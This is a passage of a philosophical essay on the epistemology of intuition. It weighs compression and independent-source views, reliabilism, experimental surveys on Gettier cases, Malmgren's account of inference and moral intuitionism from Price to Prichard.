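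In *The Rational Roles of Intuition*, Chudnoff requires more of an intuition than Bengson does, holding that the person must also seem to be aware of whatever makes the proposition true. His example is the claim that if *a* is less than 1, then 2 – 2*a* is greater than 0. Subtracting twice *a* from 2 leaves nothing when *a* is exactly 1, and leaves something when *a* is any smaller. A reader who follows this seems to see how the result depends on *a*, as well as feeling drawn to the claim. Chudnoff contrasts this with comparing √7 + √10 and √3 + √17, which most people can do only by calculating or asking someone. He gives the first sum as the larger, but it is actually the smaller, at about 5.81 against 5.86. Readers can easily miss this error, which rather supports his point that the comparison isn't intuitive.

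This requirement separates an insight from a hunch more clearly than Bengson's talk of being struck does. But it also makes the example look like a short piece of reasoning, and a compression theorist will say that the reasoning is what justifies the belief. Chudnoff accepts that thoughts and imaginings are parts of an intuition, but he holds that they combine into a single experience in which the claim seems true, and that this experience justifies the belief.

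Bealer instead thinks that intuitions count as evidence because they have a tie to the truth that holds when thinkers are in good enough cognitive conditions. He adds that people may approach such conditions only by working together over generations, and that no psychology experiment could test the tie. That protects his view from unfavorable experimental results, but the view therefore offers little guidance on how far to trust an intuition today.

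### Phenomenal conservatism and the charge of self-defeat

Michael Huemer's principle, phenomenal conservatism, is broader than any of these accounts. If it seems to someone that something is so, then in the absence of defeaters that person thereby has at least some justification for believing it. The principle covers sight, memory and intuition alike, and it sets no condition on where the seeming came from (a matter of much dispute when the source is bad). Huemer argues that its opponents undermine themselves:

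1. Leaving aside cases such as wishful thinking and self-deception, people base their beliefs on how things seem to them.
2. A belief is justified only if what it is based on is a source of justification.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, hardly any belief is justified, and that includes the belief that phenomenal conservatism is false.

The main objection to premise 1 is that seemings often accompany beliefs without being their basis. Someone who looks at a cup and believes it is there may base the belief on the visual experience, or on the cup itself, rather than on a further state of its seeming that there is a cup. Someone who adds up a bill believes the total because of the figures. Huemer can reply that each figure and each step of the addition had to seem right. This is plausible for someone who is paying attention, but less clearly true of someone who adds by habit.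 Even if each step does seem right, the belief may still be based on something else.

Reliabilists object to premise 2. They can agree that a seeming leads to the belief but say the belief is justified because the whole process, from the world through the seeming to the belief, tends to produce true beliefs. The seeming would then be part of a reliable process, not a source of justification by itself. The same seeming would justify nothing in someone whose seemings were usually wrong. Huemer finds this hard to accept because it implies that everything could seem exactly the same to two people and yet it could be reasonable for them to believe different things. Whether that is a problem for reliabilism depends on the dispute between internalists and externalists, so the argument will not persuade a committed reliabilist.

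Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is weaker than Huemer's principle, because it counts only against the view that no seemings justify beliefs. A philosopher might hold that only some do, such as those in which a person seems aware of what makes the claim true, and might base this view on a seeming of that kind. The argument does not show that this position is self-defeating.

Bealer makes a similar charge against empiricists who accept only experience as evidence, claiming that they cannot coherently deny that intuitions have evidential weight. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe*, answer that a sceptic may use an opponent's methods to show that they lead to trouble. That is a fair defence for someone who only wants to cast doubt on intuition, but it doesn't help an empiricist who also wants readers to accept a positive theory of evidence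 and has only intuitions to support it.

### Intuition and understanding

People see a stick because light travels from it to their eyes, but no light comes from sets or mere possibilities. In *Intuitions and the Understanding*, Boghossian (2016) calls it an embarrassing question how information about such things could reach anyone. Many philosophers answer that if people can tell that some propositions are true just by drawing on the concepts they use to understand them, information only has to pass from their concepts to their judgements.

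Ernest Sosa holds that an intuition is an attraction to assent based on understanding alone, and that it justifies a belief when it comes from a competence to tell truth from falsehood on that basis. Christopher Peacocke's example of the form "if A, then A or B" shows how this might work. On Peacocke's account, someone who grasps "or" implicitly grasps the rule that "A or B" is true exactly when at least one of the two is true. By that rule, "A or B" is true whenever A is, so the conditional is not false when A is true. It is not false when A is false either, because it concerns only what holds if A is true.

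This is close to the compression view, since the thinker gets a verdict from stored information by a process that may be unconscious. The two views differ on whether that information needs its own justification. Someone who infers that Jones will get the job needs a justified belief about what the president said, but someone who understands "or" doesn't need a separate justification for the rule, because following the rule is part of understanding the word.

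Chudnoff (2012), in *Is Intuition Based On Understanding?*, uses the Jordan curve theorem to challenge such accounts. The theorem states that a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. Most people find this obvious after a moment's thought. They may picture a loop, notice that it has an inside, and generalise, but that method is unreliable. Curves that people can picture have a well-defined tangent at most of their points, and anyone who generalised from them would conclude that every continuous curve does. In the nineteenth century mathematicians found continuous curves that have no tangent anywhere, and nobody can picture them. Alternatively, people may unconsciously derive the theorem from exact definitions of the concepts, but its proofs are long. Thomas Hales's formalised proof took about 20 million basic logical steps, and even a proof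 that uses advanced mathematics runs to several dense pages.

The axiom of choice raises a different problem. It states that for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Chudnoff imagines a student called Albert who has learned the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms for sets and then meets the axiom of choice. It strikes him as true. But Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms imply neither the axiom of choice nor its negation. If Albert's concept of a set contains no more than those axioms do, then no derivation from it, however fast, could have given him his intuition.

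Defenders of understanding-based accounts could say that Albert's concept of a set already includes the axiom of choice. Bealer could say something like this, because he describes a way of possessing concepts that guarantees reliable intuitions about them. Chudnoff replies that understanding was supposed to be the unmysterious part of these accounts. If understanding a claim about sets requires that much, someone has to explain how people come to understand it, and the explanation may have to mention intuition. Defenders could also deny that these intuitions justify belief. Chudnoff thinks this is desperate in the case of the curves, but a modest version is reasonable. Picturing loops may justify the belief that ordinary curves have an inside and an outside, but the same belief about curves that nobody can picture wasn't justified until there was a proof.

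The curves are also awkward for the compression view. Nobody comes to think that a loop has an inside through 20 million steps of reasoning they have since forgotten. A compression theorist can appeal to long experience of fences and drawn lines, but that experience covers only ordinary curves, so on this account the intuition should justify only the modest belief about them.

Boghossian objects to Sosa's account for two other reasons. First, philosophers understand how grasping a proposition can support belief in it when the believer derives it from an explicit definition, but few concepts have such a definition. Second, an attraction to assent, unlike the bent look of a stick in water, can itself be well or badly grounded, so he thinks it is the wrong kind of state for justification to start from.

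### Carroll's tortoise

In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, about this argument:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but declines to accept the conclusion Z, because he has not yet accepted C, the claim that if A and B are true then Z must be true. Achilles asks him to accept C, and he does. The Tortoise then points out that he has not accepted that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. Achilles writes that down as well, and the list of premises grows without end. The Tortoise never draws the conclusion because he turns every connection between premises and conclusion into another premise.

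So what takes a thinker from premises to conclusion cannot just be another premise. Some philosophers suggest that the thinker sees that the premises support the conclusion, and that this seeing is an intuition. Chudnoff supports the idea with an example in which a man with no mathematical training learns that a cone and a cylinder have the same base and height. The man is justified in inferring that the cylinder has the greater volume, but not that it has exactly three times the volume, although this follows just as surely. Chudnoff explains the difference by saying that the man can see that the first conclusion follows but can't see that the second does. He adds that, for the first conclusion to be justified, the man must draw it partly because he sees that it follows, since otherwise the insight would play no part in his inference.

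The compression view traces the justification of intuitions to earlier reasoning. If Chudnoff is right, that reasoning could pass on justification only if the thinker had an intuition at each step, which is a serious problem for the view. But a reliabilist can explain the cone example without saying that the man needs insight into support. Someone who leaps to "three times" without any grounds probably tends to make many bad leaps, whereas judging that a cylinder holds more than a cone that fits inside it is a safe habit.

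In 2003 Boghossian, who later gave intuition a role in inference himself, raised the worry that appealing to intuition to justify inference leads to a regress. Suppose someone believes that if today is the 20th then the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall, and that today is the 20th. She has an intuition that these premises support the conclusion that Argerich is playing today. Boghossian asks how the intuition helps her. As far as he can see, she must reason that the inference is valid, that anyone who knows an inference to be valid and has justified premises may draw its conclusion, and that she may therefore draw this one. But that is another inference by modus ponens. If she needs an intuition for it too, she faces the same problem again, like the Tortoise in Lewis Carroll's dialogue.

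Chudnoff replies that the worry depends on treating an intuition as only a description of how premises relate to a conclusion. A description does not by itself move anyone to act, so a thinker would have to reason from it. He proposes that an intuition of support is also something like a felt command. It directs the thinker to use the two premises, and nothing else, as her basis for believing that Argerich is playing. She obeys by making the inference, without adding a third premise.

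Chudnoff later revised the proposal in *Inferential Seemings*. He had relied on Ruth Millikan's idea of mental states so primitive that they do not separate describing from directing, but he came to think that seeing what follows from what is too sophisticated to be such a state. He now compares the intuition to a visitor saying "I am freezing" as a way of asking the host to turn down the air conditioning. The intuition directly represents that the premises support the conclusion and, in the right setting, indirectly commands the inference. Chudnoff admits that none of the usual theories of indirect requests explains how this could happen in a single mind. He offers as a model an equilateral triangle, which seems to point in any of three directions when seen alone but in just one when seen in a row of similar triangles.

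A thinker must be able to fail to carry out the command, since a person can see that a conclusion follows and then be distracted before drawing it. Chudnoff also allows that some inferences may happen automatically, with no such experience. If these habitual inferences can transmit justification without an intuition, then compressed reasoning can be good without one, and the argument from the Tortoise applies only to reasoning in which people are aware of what they are doing.

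### Whether an intuition is more than an inclination to believe

Timothy Williamson finds in himself only an inclination to believe Gettier's verdict, and likewise only an inclination to believe the naive comprehension axiom, which he resists because he knows better. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux hold that all intuitions are inclinations to believe, and that philosophers do not really use them as evidence. Someone who is sad that it is raining can reasonably conclude that he needs an umbrella, because being sad that it is raining involves believing that it is. Someone who merely hopes for rain cannot draw that conclusion, and Earlenbaugh and Molyneux think an intuition is like a hope in that a person can have it without giving its content any credence. On their view, when readers agree about a case that a philosopher describes, they share an inclination, but nobody has offered evidence.

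Bengson answers with two examples, one of an intuition without a felt inclination to believe and one of the inclination without the intuition. In the first, a physicalist philosopher is convinced that there could not be zombies, creatures physically just like people but without consciousness. It still strikes her that there could be, but she distrusts such impressions so much that she no longer feels any temptation to believe them. In the second, a scientist has read decisive evidence against his own theory. It no longer strikes him as true, but he still feels drawn to believe it because it is precious to him. Bealer adds that someone could in principle alter a person's brain to produce an inclination to believe that gold has atomic number 79, and the person would still have no insight that gold must have that number.

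The cases of the scientist and the altered brain show that some inclinations are not intuitions. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux already accept this, since they count intuitions as only one kind of inclination. The physicalist is a better counterexample, but Bengson grants that she may keep an inclination she doesn't feel, and Williamson could say that what she calls a striking impression is a faint inclination she has learned to disregard. It is hard to see how introspection could settle this. But the dispute matters much less than the argument suggests, because Sosa also takes intuitions to be attractions to assent and still holds that they justify beliefs without inference. If Williamson is right about what intuitions are, that threatens the views that rely on how intuitions feel, but not Sosa's.

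### Whether anyone can calibrate intuition

Robert Cummins (1998), in *Reflection on Reflective Equilibrium*, compares intuition with a scientific instrument. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, people could reasonably ask whether his telescope had produced them. He could point it at a distant building and then walk over to check what it had shown. To test intuitions about knowledge in the same way, a philosopher needs some other means of finding out who knows what. Cummins argues that a philosopher who had such a means would no longer need the intuitions.

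The usual reply is that sight, touch and memory cannot all be checked without relying on some of them either, yet few people conclude that they justify nothing. Cummins's comparison also assumes that intuition works like an instrument, such as a fuel gauge, which a driver needs some reason to trust. The independent-source view denies that a person needs a prior reason to trust how things seem. On this view, a lack of calibration does not by itself defeat the justification an intuition provides, though a bad calibration result would.

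This reply would be more reassuring if we could check intuitions against one another as well as we can check the senses. Mathematicians can sometimes do this through proof, which has confirmed the intuition about closed curves and refuted the one about tangents. Proof still relies on intuition, because someone has to find its basic rules compelling, but it uses simple, widely shared intuitions to test more ambitious ones. Philosophers have no comparable test for Gettier's verdict. They can compare it with verdicts on similar cases, but a person with a distorted concept of knowledge might judge all of those cases wrongly but consistently.

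### Variation with culture and order of presentation

Philosophers can check an intuition by seeing whether other people share it. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, whose friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years. Bob therefore thinks that Jill drives an American car. He does not know that her Buick has been stolen and that she has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

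| Students' background | Number | "Really knows" | "Only believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 26% | 74% |
| East Asian | 23 | 57% | 43% |
| Indian subcontinent | 23 | 61% | 39% |

The samples behind these differences were small, and if seven of the 23 East Asian students had answered the other way, their group would have matched the Western one. If the differences had held up, they would have been a problem for anyone who treats Gettier's verdict as evidence about knowledge. A philosopher's verdict might have been a product of upbringing, with no obvious reason to prefer it to the different verdict of someone raised elsewhere.

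Later studies did not find the difference. Seyedsayamdost (2015), in *On Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, tested the original stories on new and larger samples and failed to reproduce the ethnic differences. Kim and Yuan (2015) repeated the car story with East Asian and Western participants and also found no significant difference. Machery and colleagues (2017), in *Gettier Across Cultures*, tested people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and found that people in all four countries tended not to count some cases of justified true belief as knowledge. In a further study, covering 24 sites in 23 countries and 17 languages, the same group again found the verdict to be widespread, though not equally strong everywhere. On this case, Bealer's remark that people largely agree in their elementary judgements about particular cases has held up better than the 2001 result.

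This agreement removes the reason for doubt that the 2001 study seemed to give. It does not show that the verdict is true, and a compression theorist can also explain the agreement, since people everywhere learn to keep track of who knows what.

The evidence that order affects intuitions is more troublesome. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) asked 220 students whether Charles knows the temperature. A falling rock has rewired his brain so that his temperature estimates are always right, but he is unaware of this. Students were more willing to say that he knows if they had just read about a man who guesses coin flips, and less willing if they had just read about a chemist with good evidence. Neither story is relevant to whether Charles knows. Jennifer Wright (2010) found similar shifts for Charles, but not for the coin guesser or the chemist, and her participants were more confident about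 the cases where their verdicts were stable. In *Truetemp Cooled Down*, Ziółkowski and colleagues (2023) concluded that verdicts on Charles are more stable than the 2008 study suggested.

Bealer would say that none of these surveys tests intuitions in his sense, because a student who ticks a box may be guessing. That is possible, but then he could not cite the surveys that found agreement either. Bengson gives a better answer. He compares intuition to sight, which needs normal light, and lists conditions that intuition needs, such as mastery of the relevant concepts and calm, careful attention. A verdict that changes with the story read before it was probably not formed under such conditions, and someone who learns this has a defeater for the verdict. Wright's results suggest that people can partly tell which verdicts are at risk of changing, because they feel less sure of them. That fits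 Bengson's claim that hazy intuitions justify less than vivid ones, although a compression theorist would also expect confidence to be lower where past learning gives less guidance.

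## Views that reject the choice between the two

The judgement that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's example doesn't fit either view well. It is based on beliefs about Smith and the coins, as a conclusion is based on premises, but a reader can make it without believing any principle that links those premises to the conclusion. Malmgren thinks many everyday judgements are like this. If so, philosophers are wrong to assume that every justified belief is either inferential or non-inferential as they usually define those terms.

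### Premises that nobody believes

On the usual definition, as Malmgren sets it out, a person is inferentially justified in believing a conclusion only if she meets these conditions:

1. Her justification for the conclusion rests on her justification for some other belief, the premise.
2. She believes the conclusion on the basis of the premise, so that believing the premise helps to explain why she believes the conclusion.
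3. The support does not run in a circle, with the premise resting on the conclusion in turn.
4. The premise supports the conclusion, either alone or together with further premises.
5. She already has a justified belief in each of those further premises.

Smith's deduction about the coins meets all of these conditions, since his conclusion follows from two justified beliefs without any others.

Malmgren's main examples are harder to fit. In one, Bertrand reaches a verdict on Smith. In another, Peggy identifies a bird as a goat-eating nutcracker from her assistant's description. In a third, Zinar is cooking when Elif says "I'm hungry" in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. He at once takes her to be saying that she is hungry, and perhaps asking to be invited to dinner. Bertrand, Peggy and Zinar don't reflect much before judging, and afterwards they can give only a fragment of an explanation.

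Malmgren's dependence test suggests that they are all inferring. If Zinar lost his reason to think Elif had made those sounds, he would lose his reason to think she had said she was hungry. But if he had never learned Kurmanji, he could still be sure of the sounds without having any reason to think she had said she was hungry.

The test is fallible, because one thing can depend on another without being explained by it. Malmgren could not have written her paper without oxygen, but oxygen doesn't explain why she wrote it. Peggy's belief about the crown stripe seems to do more than make her judgement possible, because a different stripe would probably have led her to name a different bird, whereas the oxygen would have been there whatever Malmgren wrote.

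The independent-source view doesn't readily account for these judgements either. Peggy doesn't see the bird, so a perceptual experience of it can't justify her judgement. Bealer's intellectual seemings concern what must be so, and it isn't a necessary truth that this bird was a nutcracker or that Elif said she was hungry.

If the judgements are inferential, they should have arguments behind them. The people who made them can't supply the missing premises, so Malmgren looks at what each judgement commits a person to. Someone who judges that Sven is Scandinavian on learning that he is Swedish ought to judge the same of Agnes on learning that she is Swedish. Similarly, Bertrand ought to give the same verdict if Smith is a woman, but not if Smith has a separate way of knowing who will get the job. By varying the details, Malmgren arrives at rough generalisations that would complete each argument.

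| Person | Starting belief | Generalisation that would complete the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand | Smith's situation is as the story describes | Anyone who reaches a true belief competently but by accident, and has no other way to know it, has a justified true belief without knowledge |
| Peggy | The bird matched the assistant's description | An object belongs to a species if, in the features that count most, it is closer to the prototype of that species than to any other |
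| Zinar | Elif made certain sounds | A competent speaker who utters a sentence says what it means in that context, and also makes a request if that is the most relevant thing she could be doing |

Condition 5 requires Peggy to have a justified belief in the generalisation about prototypes before she names the bird, but she may not even have the concept of a prototype. Zinar may never have wondered what turns a statement into a request. The support for Bertrand's generalisation would come from verdicts like his own. So all three pass the dependence test but fail condition 5.

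If the generalisation is instead a rule that Bertrand follows, he may meet condition 5, but so would people whose verdicts are plainly unjustified. For example, a reader might move from the same beliefs about the story to the same conclusion because he denies knowledge to anyone called Smith. Malmgren argues that a theory of justification still has to explain why Bertrand is better justified than a reader who merely jumps to the conclusion, and condition 5 no longer helps to explain this.

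### Hidden information that beliefs can correct

Malmgren proposes that information can contribute to a person's justification even if the person doesn't believe it. The information must be stored in a mental state, or built into a mental process, that represents how the world is and helps to cause the judgement. The person cannot inspect the information, but it must be integrated with their beliefs, which means that it and a wide range of those beliefs affect each other in ways that depend on their content. Malmgren calls such information "collaterally available".

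Early stages of vision are not integrated in this way, which is why the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion still look unequal after you measure them. Peggy's hidden information about birds is more responsive to what she learns. Suppose she reads that a close relative of the nutcracker, with the same crown stripe, has begun nesting nearby. The next time her assistant calls out that stripe, she will probably hesitate, even if she doesn't consciously recall what she read.

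This responsiveness is Malmgren's reason for thinking that hidden information can justify a belief. A belief has to be justified before it can support another belief, because the believer can call it to mind and revise it when the evidence changes. People can't do this with hidden information, so it is neither justified nor unjustified, like the bent look of a stick in water. But if it is integrated, it will tend to improve when a person works at getting her beliefs right, and to get worse when her beliefs do. She has no such influence over the early stages of vision.

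Malmgren agrees with compression theorists that an intuitive verdict draws on a body of hidden information. She also agrees with defenders of the independent-source view that something not itself justified can help to justify a belief. She leaves open whether this is an unusual form of inferential justification or a third kind of justification.

Hidden information can have a bad origin and still be integrated, which raises a difficulty. Suppose Peggy longs to see a goat-eating nutcracker, and over the years her hopes have led her to recognise one on weaker and weaker evidence. Her hidden standards may still respond to what she reads about birds. Yet her wishes seem to damage her justification, and it is hard to explain how they do so if the standards themselves cannot be unjustified. Malmgren says that reliability has a role in the account she eventually favours. Reliability would help explain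 the damage, because Peggy's hopes will often lead her to name the wrong bird.

### Reliabilism and hidden reasoning

Reliabilists judge whether a belief is justified by how often the process that produced it leads to error. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, listed processes that leave beliefs unjustified, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, and processes that justify them, such as sight, memory and good reasoning. He concluded that the two groups differ in how often they lead to true beliefs. He left the required rate vague but set it below 100%.

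Goldman gives separate rules for processes that take beliefs as input and processes that do not. Sight, for instance, starts from light reaching the eye, and a belief that comes from sight is justified if sight usually produces true beliefs. Deduction starts from beliefs, so we cannot expect it to produce true conclusions when those beliefs are false. A deduced belief is therefore justified if its premises are justified and deduction has what Goldman calls conditional reliability, meaning that it usually leads to true conclusions when the premises are true.

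On this theory, the amount of hidden processing behind a judgement does not in itself affect how justified the judgement is. Suppose two nurses are each right about sepsis nine times out of ten. One nurse's brain combines forty cues in a long series of unconscious calculations, while the other's has learned to associate a certain shade of grey with infection. If neither process takes beliefs as input, the two nurses' judgements are equally justified. Hidden reasoning can still affect justification by making errors more or less frequent, or by starting from unjustified beliefs.

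Goldman treats intuitions about logic in the same way. He says that "seeing" a simple logical truth is a very fast process involving mental operations that people can't separate by introspection. He compares it to the calculations that savants perform but can't report. Modus ponens was a problem for the compression view because no premises could be found for it. A reliabilist can offer a justification without premises, because the intuition only has to come from a process that usually gets simple logical truths right.

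Bertrand's verdict also becomes easier to explain. It is based on beliefs about Smith, so it is justified only if those beliefs are justified and the process that leads from them to the verdict is conditionally reliable. Bertrand doesn't need to believe a principle about luck. The reader who denies knowledge to everyone called Smith uses a process that will often go wrong, so his verdict is unjustified. Malmgren mentions this solution but thinks that the relation between justification and reliability is more complex than it assumes.

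One complication is deciding which process someone has used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) illustrates this "generality problem" with a man who sees a maple tree outside his window on a sunny afternoon. His belief comes from perception, from vision, and from the visual experience of a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and these may have different success rates. The problem is acute for intuitions. Bertrand's verdict and the belief in the naive comprehension axiom both come from "intuition", but such a broad process may produce true beliefs about everyday knowledge and false ones about sets.

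Jack Lyons proposes describing a process by the procedure the mind carries out and any psychological factors that affect its performance in a regular way. That is sensible for vision, which scientists understand fairly well, but nobody has a comparable description of how people judge Gettier cases. Other reliabilists rely on common sense. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and found that viewers largely agreed on which verbs described how the characters had reached them. Viewers' estimates of the characters' reliability also rose and fell with their judgements of whether the characters were justified, which supports the link between reliability and justification in ordinary thinking. These findings would help less with Bertrand if most people said only that he had thought about the story.

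### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour's best-known objection to reliabilism is the case of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers, or for or against his having one. His clairvoyance gives him the belief that the President is in New York City, without any mental picture of the President. BonJour thinks that Norman is not justified in believing this, although a reliable process produced the belief.

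Keith Lehrer tells a similar story about a man he calls Mr Truetemp. A surgeon has put a tiny device in Truetemp's head without telling him. It measures the temperature and causes him to have accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp accepts these thoughts without asking where they come from. Lehrer says that Truetemp does not know what the temperature is, even when he gets it exactly right. (Charles, the man with the rewired brain in the surveys about order effects, is a version of Truetemp.)

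The cases suggest that reliability is not enough. As far as Norman can tell, his belief is no better than a guess, and BonJour thinks it irresponsible of him to accept it. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, replies that BonJour's arguments depend on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility. Norman's case also gives little support to the independent-source view. If he also had a strong impression that the President was in New York, phenomenal conservatism would imply that he had some justification for believing it, but many people who deny that Norman's belief is justified in the original case would probably deny it here too.

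In a later version of his theory, Goldman tries to explain why people judge Norman's belief unjustified even though his clairvoyance is reliable in the story. He suggests that they learn from experience which ways of forming beliefs tend to work and keep mental lists of good and bad ones. They notice that clairvoyance resembles telepathy and other disreputable powers, and so reject his belief. This is a compression account of an intuition, since it traces the verdict to what people have learned about track records. It may well be the correct psychology, but if it only explains why people *call* the belief unjustified, BonJour can accept it and still hold that they are right.

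Lyons instead adds a condition to reliabilism. He says a non-inferential belief is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through a combination of learning and innate constraints, and whose workings the person can't observe as a train of reasoning. Human vision meets this condition, but Truetemp's device does not, and neither does Norman's clairvoyance if it came from something like a recent encounter with radioactive waste. The neonatal nurses' judgements would probably meet it, since the nurses learned to recognise sick infants over years of practice. But the condition commits Lyons to saying that Norman could be justified if he had been born with his clairvoyance and had refined it as he grew up. That seems acceptable to me only if his clairvoyance would then be something close to an extra sense.

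A third reply is that Norman's clairvoyance gives him some justification, which he then loses because he has reason for doubt. On Goldman's account of defeat, a belief loses its justification if the believer has another reliable process available and using it would have led them to drop the belief. A sensible person with an unexplained belief about the President's whereabouts might well check it against what he knows of how people learn such things. But BonJour's story gives Norman no evidence against clairvoyance, so it is unclear what he would find by checking.

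Another objection is that reliability isn't necessary for justification. People deceived by a demon could have experiences exactly like ours. Nearly all their perceptual beliefs would be false, yet these beliefs seem as reasonable as our own. Goldman's lists can explain this reaction, because sight is on the list of good processes and the victims appear to be using it. Other reliabilists say that the victims are blameless but not justified. If so, someone whose intuitions were systematically false could be blameless in trusting them without being justified.

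### Whether philosophers use intuitions as evidence

BonJour and Lehrer appear to use intuitive verdicts as evidence against a theory. Timothy Williamson, Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch each reject some version of the claim that philosophers use intuitions this way. If arguments support the verdicts, it matters much less to philosophers whether intuitions are compressed reasoning or an independent source of justification, because anyone can read and assess the arguments.

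Williamson thinks that the evidence against the old definition of knowledge is that Smith does not know, not that people find this intuitive. A philosopher who retreats to the psychological claim must explain why a fact about people's minds shows anything about knowledge, which Williamson thinks gives sceptics an unnecessary advantage. Deutsch says that what matters is whether a case really is a counterexample, and that philosophers should answer anyone who doubts it by giving reasons. Cappelen examined philosophical texts for judgements with the features that theorists ascribe to intuitions, such as a special feel and no need for justification, and concluded that philosophers do not rely on them.

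Gettier's paper seems to fit this description. Ichikawa (2012), in *Intuition in Contemporary Philosophy*, points out that Gettier never mentions intuition when he presents the case, and Gettier does give a reason for his verdict. But Ichikawa also describes the reply that philosophers might report a verdict without mentioning the intuition behind it. Chemists do something similar when they check the colour of a sample by looking at it, then report the colour in their articles, rarely mentioning anyone's visual experience. Use of the word "intuitively" is also weak evidence that a philosopher is relying on intuition, since the word may only soften a claim. If a philosopher denied that anyone owns anything, Ichikawa could naturally reply that, intuitively, he owns a tweed jacket, though his evidence for owning it is presumably more ordinary.

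How philosophers use verdicts is better evidence than the words they choose. Reliabilists changed their theories in response to Norman and the demon's victims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intuition notes that they usually try to accommodate the verdict about the demon case or explain it away, rather than deny that the case poses a problem. Judith Jarvis Thomson was more explicit in her 1971 defence of abortion. She asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. She expected them to find it outrageous to be required to stay connected, and took this reaction to suggest that something was wrong with a plausible argument against abortion.

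Those who deny that intuitions serve as evidence can answer that philosophers often use cases to explain a position instead. A story about a clairvoyant, for example, helps readers understand what reliabilism implies. This is surely true of many examples in philosophy, including some in the middle of an argument. But it does not explain why reliabilists revised their theory, since understanding an implication gives nobody a reason to avoid it unless it also seems false.

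Williamson could say that the reason for the revision was that Norman is unjustified, not anyone's intuition about him. This leaves open how philosophers know that he is unjustified. They might cite BonJour's argument that Norman is irresponsible, which works only if irresponsible beliefs are unjustified. Gettier's reason works only if a belief that is true by that sort of luck is not knowledge. Like Bertrand's generalisation, these principles draw support from verdicts on cases, so philosophers who give these arguments must still say what justifies the verdicts. Bengson and Michael Devitt add that a philosopher can argue for a verdict while also relying on its being intuitive.

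Andow (2016) argues in *Abduction by Philosophers* that the disagreement is smaller than the slogans suggest. Williamson does not deny that ordinary capacities for judgement supply philosophers with evidence, and Deutsch does not really deny that recognising a counterexample ultimately takes some sort of intuition. Cappelen's findings count against a rich notion of intuition but not against a thinner one. Andow recommends thinking of philosophy as a search for the theory that best explains all the available evidence, including what people find intuitive and what is known about how those intuitions arise.

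Andow separates the evidence a philosopher has from the evidence they cite in an argument. He would cite Gettier cases against the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. But his evidence also includes how firmly he holds to the verdict after reflection, his failed attempts to see the matter as people who disagree do, and the lack of any strong reason to doubt his ability to recognise knowledge. An intuition can therefore affect whether he is justified even if it is not a premise in any argument he gives. Andow offers this only as a starting point, and it does not settle how much weight an intuition should have or whether its support is inferential.

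## The dispute in moral philosophy

Much of the recent argument about moral intuitions concerns two imagined cases. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people tied to a track. A bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, which Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed in 1985, the bystander is on a bridge above the track next to a large man. If the bystander pushes him off, the trolley will kill him and stop before it reaches the five. Bedke notes in *Intuitionism in Ethics* that people tend to approve of pulling the lever but not of pushing the man.

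One person dies and five survive in each case, so the two verdicts are awkward for consequentialists, who hold that an act is right if it has the best results. The verdicts suit deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, but deontologists still have to find a morally relevant difference between the cases. On the independent-source view, the fact that pushing the man seems wrong is itself a reason to believe that it is wrong. A compression theorist will ask what reasoning or learning produced the impression, and whether the impression is reliable in such an unusual situation.

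### Seeing that an act is wrong

In *How Do We Know What's Right?*, the eighteenth-century Welsh minister Richard Price answers philosophers such as Francis Hutcheson and David Hume, who traced moral judgements to feeling. Price says that people perceive right and wrong with the understanding, which also grasps truths about number and proportion. In his view, "right" is a simple idea because nobody can define it except with synonyms, and people can get a simple idea only by perceiving it immediately. He adds that we must approve of some actions without a further reason, because otherwise every reason would need another and we could never approve of anything.

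Mill accepted this regress argument for knowledge in general, and it has the same limit in ethics. The starting point could be the badness of suffering, as many consequentialists think, rather than a judgement about the footbridge case.

Price also appeals to experience. He regards the feelings that usually accompany moral judgements as effects of seeing that an act is right or wrong, like the pleasure of discovering a truth. He asks readers to compare their idea of right with their idea of two lines being equal, and expects them to find that both ideas describe the object and not a sensation. Many readers will agree, but Peirce's examples of the coins and the conjuror suggest that how a judgement feels is not a reliable guide to where it came from. Some recent defenders of moral intuition reject Price's contrast between understanding and feeling. As Bedke describes Antti Kauppinen's view,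 indignation makes an act appear unjust, and this appearance can justify a belief as other appearances can.

In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard specified more exactly which part of a moral judgement is immediate. He accepted that people may have to do some ordinary thinking first. For example, someone may not see that telling a story would be wrong until they realise it would hurt someone in the audience, or that they ought to give X a present until they remember that X once did them a kindness. Once people have the facts, Prichard argued, they recognise the obligation directly, as they recognise that a three-sided figure must have three angles.

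Prichard used this to explain why people ask for reasons in ethics. In his view, the reason given for "You ought to give X a present" only completes the description of the act, which is repaying a kindness. Likewise, the bystander on the footbridge has to work out that the man's fall would stop the trolley and kill him, but this is reasoning about weight and motion, not moral reasoning.

The resulting judgement still depends on other beliefs by Malmgren's test. If the woman finds that she has confused X with someone else, she loses her reason to think she owes X a present. Prichard could accept this, because his view requires only that her step from "this would repay a kindness" to "I ought to do it" needs no further justification. Verdicts on Gettier's case raised the same issue.

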